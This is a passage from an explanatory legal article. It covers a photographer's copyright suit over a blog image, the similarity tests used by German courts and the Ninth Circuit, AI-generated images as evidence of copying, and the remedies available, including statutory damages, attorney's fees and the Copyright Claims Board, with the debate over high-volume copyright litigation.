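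Digital Camera World's *German court rules against photographer whose 'original' image was used* quotes in English the court's published principles, which generally protect only a photograph's composition, perspective, lighting and use of sharpness or blur, and leave its subject free for others to use. The Decoder's *German court rules AI comic adaptation of copyrighted photo doesn't violate* reports that the judges found none of the protected features in the comic. They looked for recognizable creative elements of the original instead of comparing the overall impression, following a recent European Court of Justice ruling.

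This decision would help the breeder only a little, because it came in preliminary proceedings under German law and depended on what the tool had changed. Duhanic (2026), in *Copyright liability for AI-outputs*, summarizes it as covering a tool that takes only the unprotected subject, not the photographer's technical execution. A cartoon that kept Vedros's composition could therefore infringe even by the German court's standard. American courts have also been more willing to credit a photographer for creating the subject, which would help someone who stages his pictures.

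### The Miles Davis tattoo

The closest American case to uploading a photograph to an AI is the Ninth Circuit's *Sedlik v. Von Drachenberg* (2026), which involved tracing paper. According to the opinion, Jeffrey Sedlik photographed the jazz musician Miles Davis in 1989 with a finger raised to his lips. Sedlik adjusted Davis's fingers to represent a series of musical notes, chose the clothes and jewelry, directed the expression and set the lighting.

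In 2017 the tattoo artist Katherine Von Drachenberg, known as Kat Von D, offered a free tattoo to a friend who played the trumpet, and he sent Sedlik's photograph as the reference. She traced it, made a stencil from the tracing, applied it to his arm and shaded the tattoo by hand. The tattoo is a realistic portrait of Davis in the same pose as in the photograph.

Sedlik sued, and in January 2024 a jury examined the tattoo on the friend's arm. It found that the tattoo, the tracing and four social media posts were not substantially similar to the photograph. Four other posts showed Von Drachenberg working with the photograph in the background. She conceded that these were substantially similar, but the jury found them to be fair use.

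The Ninth Circuit uses a two-part test for substantial similarity, and a plaintiff must satisfy both parts. The extrinsic test objectively compares the works' protected elements, and judges can sometimes apply it before trial. Under the intrinsic test, a jury decides without expert help whether an ordinary observer would find the expression similar. Courts often describe this as comparing the works' "total concept and feel", a phrase that Bloomberg Law's *Tattoo Copyright Case Sparks Calls to Replace ‘Similarity’ Test* traces to a 1970 dispute over greeting cards.

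On January 2, 2026, three Ninth Circuit judges upheld the verdict. They were reluctant to disturb a jury's finding on the intrinsic test, and because Sedlik had lost on that test, they did not rule on the extrinsic one. Two of the judges, Kim Wardlaw and Anthony Johnstone, agreed only because precedent bound them. The law firm MSK quotes Johnstone as writing that "a test that produces such a result cannot be right".

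Morgan Lewis' *Judges Criticize Ninth Circuit's Copyright Infringement Test in Concurring Opinions* (2026) explains two of the judges' complaints. Wardlaw pointed out that comparing works by their "total concept" may conflict with section 102(b), which excludes concepts from protection. Johnstone objected that the test is lopsided because a defendant who loses can often get an appeals court to review the extrinsic test, while a plaintiff who loses before the jury on the intrinsic test has almost no chance on appeal.

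On June 9, Chief Judge Murguia (2026), in *Sedlik v. Von Drachenberg*, announced that a majority of the court's active judges had voted to rehear the case en banc, and vacated the January opinion. En banc means before the full court, but the Ninth Circuit has so many judges that it normally uses a panel of eleven. On September 29, Sedlik's lawyer urged that panel to abolish the intrinsic test, according to Law360's *En Banc 9th Circ. Mulls Copyright Test Change In Tattoo Case*. The court had announced no decision by early December. Experts told the legal news service MLex that the court may modify or abandon the test (Robertson, 2026, *US Ninth Circuit en banc review could reshape copyright intrinsic test*).

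The change would not favor photographers in every case. Sedlik would benefit if judges compared only protected elements, because so many of his choices about pose and light appear in the tattoo. Someone who had merely described Vedros's photograph in a prompt might benefit too, since an objective comparison would exclude the shared idea before it could sway a jury. The outcome will not bind Brann. The Third Circuit also relies on an ordinary observer, but in *Tanksley v. Daniels* (2018) it asked whether that observer would believe the defendant had copied protected parts of the work.

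### Lemley's argument about similarity

Lemley thinks generative AI will strain these rules far more than any dispute over a tattoo. Copyright protects expression but not ideas, which made sense when expression was the hard part. With an image generator, a person supplies the idea and the machine produces most of the expression. Copyright then doesn't protect most of the person's contribution, and the features that make the picture attractive have no human author.

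Lemley argues that the similarity test breaks down for a related reason. If two people each ask Midjourney for an impressionist painting of penguins having a picnic at a beach, they may get similar pictures without seeing each other's. Similarity used to suggest copying because two people were unlikely to make the same detailed choices by chance. When the same model generates those details for both, similarity is much weaker evidence of copying. He would have courts rely less on it and demand better evidence of access, such as a plausible account of how the defendant saw the plaintiff's prompt.

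Lemley's argument is strongest when the plaintiff's own picture is AI-made, and it applies only partly to Vedros. Vedros made his own choices, so a generated picture that closely matches them still needs an explanation. If the breeder did not copy them, the model may have learned them from his photograph. Lemley is right, however, that a broad resemblance is now very weak evidence of copying. Any generated picture of a dog on a scale will look something like Vedros's, and any customer of the same service could get a similar one. In a lawsuit over such a picture, the prompt and any uploaded file would usually be better evidence than the picture itself, so a website owner who had typed only the idea would have good reason to keep the record.

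## What can the photographer recover, and was the case worth bringing?

Vedros will probably recover between $750 and a few thousand dollars, far less than it usually costs to take a copyright lawsuit this far. He can come out ahead only if the breeder also has to pay most of his legal fees. By early December 2026, more than six months after Brann's ruling, no public report of a damages award, settlement, fee request or appeal had appeared. The parties may have settled quietly, since the end of a case this small would attract little notice.

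### Actual damages, profits and statutory damages

Under section 504 of the Copyright Act, Vedros can ask for his actual damages plus any profits the breeder made from the infringement. Until final judgment, he can instead choose statutory damages, which require no proof of loss or profit.

For a copied photograph, actual damages are usually the license fee the owner should have received. Courts estimate that fee as the price a willing buyer would have paid a willing seller for that use at that time. Goldman thinks Vedros's actual damages should be near zero because the post had only 43 views. That may be slightly too low, because a business normally pays for a blog picture before it knows how many people will read the post. But Vedros would have to prove the fee, which is difficult if he had no standard licensing program for the picture.

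The breeder's profits would be even harder to prove. Vedros would have to connect the picture to sales of dog food or puppies, and some of the 43 views may have come from the lawyers.

Statutory damages normally range from $750 to $30,000. The maximum rises to $150,000 if the owner proves that the infringement was willful, meaning that the infringer knew it was infringing or recklessly ignored the possibility. The minimum falls to $200 if the infringer proves that it did not know it was infringing and had no reason to think so. Each range applies per work, so Vedros gets one award for one photograph no matter how many people saw it. Dividing the possible awards by the number of views shows how loosely they relate to the size of the audience:

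| Statutory award | When it applies | Amount per view |
|---|---|---|
| $200 | Minimum for innocent infringement | $4.65 |
| $750 | Ordinary minimum | $17.44 |
| $30,000 | Ordinary maximum | $697.67 |
| $150,000 | Maximum for willful infringement | $3,488.37 |

Courts set the amount by considering the license fee, the infringer's gains and state of mind, and the amount needed to deter others. Brann found little actual market harm, which favors an award near the bottom of the range. But according to Goldman, Brann also accepted that unlicensed copying had to be deterred somewhat, even if Vedros had no standard licensing program. Goldman expects a few thousand dollars at most. The breeder would have trouble getting below $750, because a business that often uses stock photos on its blog has reason to know that photos have copyright owners.

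A jury might set the amount instead of Brann. In *Feltner v. Columbia Pictures Television* (1998), the Supreme Court held that either side in a copyright case has a right to have a jury decide statutory damages. A jury trial over a few thousand dollars would cost both sides more than the amount in dispute.

### Why the 2014 registration matters

Under section 412 of the Copyright Act, the owner of a published work can normally recover statutory damages and attorney's fees only if they registered the work before the infringement began. The only grace period is for owners who register within three months of first publication.

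The picture appeared in 2007, and Vedros registered it on April 22, 2014, years after the grace period ended. But the breeder first posted it on February 4, 2016, more than 21 months after the registration, so both remedies remain available.

If he had registered a month after the post, he could have recovered only his actual damages and the breeder's profits, and would have had to pay his own lawyers. Few lawyers would take such a case over a single blog picture. Later views of the post would not have helped him, because courts generally treat continued use of the same picture as one infringement that began with the first use.

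Pool World, a pool and grill store in Spokane, benefited from this rule. Prepared Food Photos sued the store in 2023 over a food photograph it had put on its website in 2010. Public Citizen, an advocacy group that helped defend Pool World, explains that the store did not have to worry about statutory damages or the other side's legal fees because its use had begun long before Prepared Food Photos registered the picture.

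### What other photographers have recovered

The lawsuit most like Vedros's is *Giron v. Line Financial Health Network*. Joe Giron, a rock photographer, sued the company behind a financial app over a blog post that used his picture of Kurt Cobain. The company published the post on Cobain's birthday in 2023, with a reminder to file taxes. A contractor had downloaded the picture from a wallpaper website, believing it was free.

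In February 2026, Judge Edward Chen ruled that Giron had proved the basic elements of infringement but had no evidence of actual damages, according to Advertising Law Updates' *Use of Kurt Cobain Photo in Blog Post is Copyright Infringement*. Giron had produced no earlier licenses or price lists, and Chen thought it too speculative to say that one tax advertisement would make the picture harder to license. Giron could not recover profits either, since the post drew few clicks, if any, and the tax service had never made a profit. Chen also found that the company had not infringed willfully, partly because it removed the picture promptly after a complaint. Giron could still receive up to $30,000 in statutory damages, plus attorney's fees, if he overcame the company's remaining defenses.

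If Vedros has no licensing records for his picture, he will need statutory damages for the same reason as Giron. He might get somewhat more if the breeder left the picture up after learning of his claim. The breeder took it down only during the litigation, but Goldman does not say when.

Prepared Food Photos, the company that sued Pool World, did much worse in a case against a small Milwaukee grocery. PetaPixel's *Photo of Pork Chop at the Center of Lawsuit* reports that in September 2020 the store's floor manager searched online for "fresh pork chops" and posted one of the company's pictures on Facebook to promote a one-week sale. The company claimed it sold access to its pictures only by subscription, for at least $999 a month, and asked for two years' fees, or $23,976.

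In October 2024, a jury set actual damages at $200 and statutory damages at $1,000. The company chose the $200, presumably because it hoped to have the actual damages raised to the full $23,976. The judge refused to raise them, noting that agencies such as Getty and Shutterstock license comparable single pictures for well under $200. The $200 award was the jury's estimate of the company's loss, not the statutory minimum for innocent infringers, which is also $200.

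A Florida judge's award against the resort company Sandals was closer to what Vedros might expect. Salvatore (2025) reports in *Sandals Owes Longtime Ad Partner $50K In Copyright Trial* that Sandals owed a former advertising partner nearly $50,000 for 33 photos and videos, or about $1,500 each. More than 600 other works did not qualify for damages.

Michael Gaffney, once Muhammad Ali's personal photographer, won far more. A New York jury awarded him $1.65 million in statutory damages against the brand licensing company Authentic Brands Group and a subsidiary. Bloomberg Law's *Fees Award Doubles Muhammad Ali Photographer’s $1.6 Million Win* (2026) reports that the companies had known since at least 2018 that they had exceeded their license for his pictures of Ali, but they kept infringing. The jury imposed the maximum of $150,000 per work, so the award corresponds to eleven works.

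*Muhammad Ali Ex-Photog Copyright Verdict Kept Mostly Intact* (Salvatore, 2025) reports that even in Gaffney's case, the judge cut a $750,000 profits award to less than $5,000, while leaving the statutory damages alone. The breeder copied one picture, and neither Goldman nor Reed Smith reports any finding that it did so willfully, so Gaffney's award is a poor guide to what Vedros should expect.

### Will the breeder have to pay Vedros's lawyers?

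In the United States, each side in a lawsuit normally pays its own lawyers, but Section 505 of the Copyright Act lets a judge award reasonable attorney's fees to the winner, whether that is the copyright owner or the defendant. Under *Fogerty v. Fantasy* (1994), judges consider whether the loser's position was frivolous or unreasonable, what motivated the loser, and whether fees are needed to compensate the winner or deter others.

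Gaffney received $1.9 million in fees and costs in March 2026, because the judge thought the verdict alone was not enough to deter sophisticated companies that had knowingly infringed. But a large verdict does not guarantee fees. *Request for Fees and Costs by Haiti Earthquake Photojournalist Denied by SDNY* (Esquenet and Bulger, 2015) describes a photographer who won $1.2 million and still had to pay his own lawyers.

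In the pork chop case, Prepared Food Photos asked for $69,255 in fees, about 346 times its damages. The store's owner, Sharif Jaber, asked for $50,250 because the jury had held his company liable but not him. In March 2026 the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Wisconsin refused both requests in *Prepared Food Photos, Inc. v. Jaber* (2026). Judge J. P. Stadtmueller reasoned that each side had partly won and partly lost, so neither was the "prevailing party" that section 505 requires. Both sides appealed.

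That reasoning would not help the breeder, because Vedros brought one claim against one defendant and won it. The breeder's AI argument may also help Vedros get fees, since Brann said it had no legal support. The breeder can reply that its main defense was reasonable. *Sokolskyfilm* is good evidence for this, because a California judge in that case accepted a fair use defense on broadly similar facts a month later.

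The amount of any fee award is also uncertain. The Supreme Court took its list of factors for awarding fees from *Lieb v. Topstone Industries* (1986), a Third Circuit decision that also allows judges to consider the damages and the parties' finances when they set the amount. A small business whose blog post had 43 views has a good argument for paying only part of the photographer's legal fees.

A small award can also be a reason to grant attorney's fees. The Seventh Circuit, the appeals court now considering the pork chop case, has suggested that an owner who seeks a small sum and wins it may deserve a presumption in favor of fees. Without fees, people could commit small infringements with little risk, because suing them would always cost the owner more than the award.

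### Why not the Copyright Claims Board?

Goldman asks why Vedros did not use the Copyright Claims Board (CCB), a tribunal within the US Copyright Office for small disputes. Congress created it in 2020, and it began hearing claims in 2022. The parties don't need lawyers, proceedings are usually in writing and by video, and filing a claim costs $100. Filing a federal lawsuit costs $405, according to the docket for another suit filed by Craig Sanders, whose firm represents Vedros (PacerMonitor, 2024).

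The Board can award at most $30,000 per case. Statutory damages cannot exceed $15,000 per work, or $7,500 if the owner registered too late to satisfy section 412. Vedros would have qualified for the higher cap, which is several times what Goldman expects him to win in court. The Board cannot increase an award for willfulness, but that would matter to Vedros only if he had strong evidence that the infringement was willful.

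The caps therefore don't explain why he went to court. Goldman suggests that the photographer's lawyers may have wanted a fee award, which the Board can grant only for bad-faith conduct and ordinarily only up to $5,000. A photographer who could handle the claim himself might not mind, but a law firm would have to take its pay from a small award.

Goldman also suggests that the firm, Sanders Law Group, was rationing its claims, because the Board limits how many a law firm can file in a year. The firm does bring a lot of copyright cases. PacerMonitor (2025) lists three that it filed between January 6 and January 17, 2025, two in New York and one in Massachusetts, each for a different client.

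Vedros could not have forced the breeder to use the Board. A defendant can opt out for any reason within 60 days of receiving the claim, and the owner must then sue in federal court or drop the claim. Congress included this right because the Board has no juries and its members are not federal judges. The right also weakens the Board, since a defendant can opt out hoping that the owner won't pay for a federal lawsuit. Neither Goldman nor Reed Smith reports whether Vedros tried the Board first.

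### How could he sue in 2024 over a post from 2016?

The three-year period for suing would have ended in February 2019 if it had started on the day the breeder posted the picture. But in *William A. Graham Co. v. Haughey* (2009), the Third Circuit adopted the discovery rule for copyright cases. Vedros's suit was therefore timely if he neither found the post nor had reason to find it more than three years before he sued.

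The breeder could have argued that a professional with image search tools should have found the picture sooner. Other courts have been wary of that argument. In *Michael Grecco Productions v. RADesign* (2024), the Second Circuit rejected a special rule that experienced photographers should discover infringements earlier than other people. A post with so few views would also be easy to miss.

The Supreme Court has never decided whether the discovery rule applies to copyright. In *Warner Chappell Music v. Nealy* (2024), it assumed that the rule applied and held that an owner with a timely claim can recover damages no matter how old the infringement is. Three justices dissented because they doubted that the rule applied and thought the Court should have considered that question first.

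Vedros might also have argued that the breeder infringed again within the three years before he sued. Under *Petrella v. Metro-Goldwyn-Mayer* (2014), each separate infringing act has its own three-year period. Goldman's complaint about old web pages is based on this rule. Courts disagree about whether leaving an old picture on a website is a new infringement or the continuing effect of posting it.

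The breeder apparently did not raise the deadline. A court normally considers it only if the defendant raises it in time, so the breeder may have given up what could have been its best defense. Pool World did raise it, and Public Citizen's *Prepared Food Photos v. Pool World* sets out the store's argument that a 2023 suit over a 2010 picture came many years too late. After the store asked for summary judgment on this ground, the photo company dropped its claim and paid the store a confidential amount, so the court never ruled on the argument.

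### The dispute over high-volume lawsuits

Critics of high-volume copyright litigation object mainly to the settlement demands that precede it. *Blunting Copyright Enforcers' Excessive Settlement Demands* (Feirman, 2020) describes a typical letter, which warns a business that it could owe up to $150,000 for posting one image and offers to settle for a few thousand dollars if it pays quickly. Prepared Food Photos demanded more, asking a family-owned fried chicken restaurant in Louisiana to pay $30,000 within 21 days, according to Public Citizen's *Prepared Food Photos Faces Financial Repercussions from Copyright Trolling*.

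These letters work because defending a lawsuit is expensive. Pool World and the online publisher National Law Review, which received similar demands, filed a brief supporting Jaber in his appeal. The *Brief of Pool World, Inc. and National Law Forum LLC* (2026) cites a lawyers' survey that puts the cost of taking even a low-value copyright case through summary judgment at $100,000. A business with a good defense might therefore still pay $5,000 to avoid the lawsuit.

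Pool World and National Law Review call the company a "copyright troll", meaning an owner whose main business is collecting settlements. From 2018 to 2024 it earned $527,119 from subscriptions and about $7.8 million from judgments and settlements. It has not registered a new photograph since 2017, and some subscribers paid as little as $95 a month, although it claimed a $999 minimum. Both businesses have reason to portray the company badly, but the income figures come from its own financial records.

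They also report that several businesses responded by mailing the company a check for $750, the ordinary statutory minimum, and that the company neither cashed the checks nor sued. They infer that it would rather forgo the money than let other targets learn that it accepts small payments.

But photographers have a good reason to want more than the license fee. Suppose a license costs $50 and the owner catches one copier in ten. If each caught copier pays only $50, copying costs $5 on average, and nobody has a financial reason to buy a license. At the $750 minimum, copying costs $75 on average, so the license is cheaper. At $30,000, copying costs $3,000 on average, sixty times the license fee. With these numbers, an award near the minimum is enough to deter copying, and a demand for $30,000 is hard to defend as deterrence.

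Handling many similar cases can also make small claims affordable. Few photographers can spend $100,000 to collect $750, but a firm can reuse its work across cases and settle most of them early. Pool World and National Law Review accept that an owner may file many lawsuits if it is still creating valuable works and does not live mainly off damages. They also accept that a court might reasonably award fees when the owner asks for a modest sum and the defendant refuses to pay anything.

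Vedros does not fit their description of a troll. He is a working photographer who staged an original picture, and the breeder did not deny infringing his copyright. His law firm's many cases are weak evidence against him when we don't know what the firm demanded from the breeder. Goldman doesn't know either, though he has often seen photographers demand so much that defendants would rather fight.

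The case still looks like a poor investment. If Vedros's side spent $100,000, the figure in the survey, and he wins $3,000, he would break even only if the breeder paid $97,000 of his fees. His firm may have spent much less, but even a $20,000 bill would leave a $17,000 gap. The lawsuit makes more financial sense for a firm with many similar cases, because taking one this far may persuade other defendants to settle.

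The breeder could also have kept its costs down by making an early offer under Rule 68 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which lets a defendant offer to have the court enter judgment against it for a stated sum. If Vedros had refused the offer and then won no more than that sum, he would have owed the court costs the breeder incurred after the offer and could not have recovered his own legal fees from that period. An offer of a few thousand dollars would have put real pressure on him to settle, and it would probably have cost the breeder less than arguing that AI could have made the photograph.
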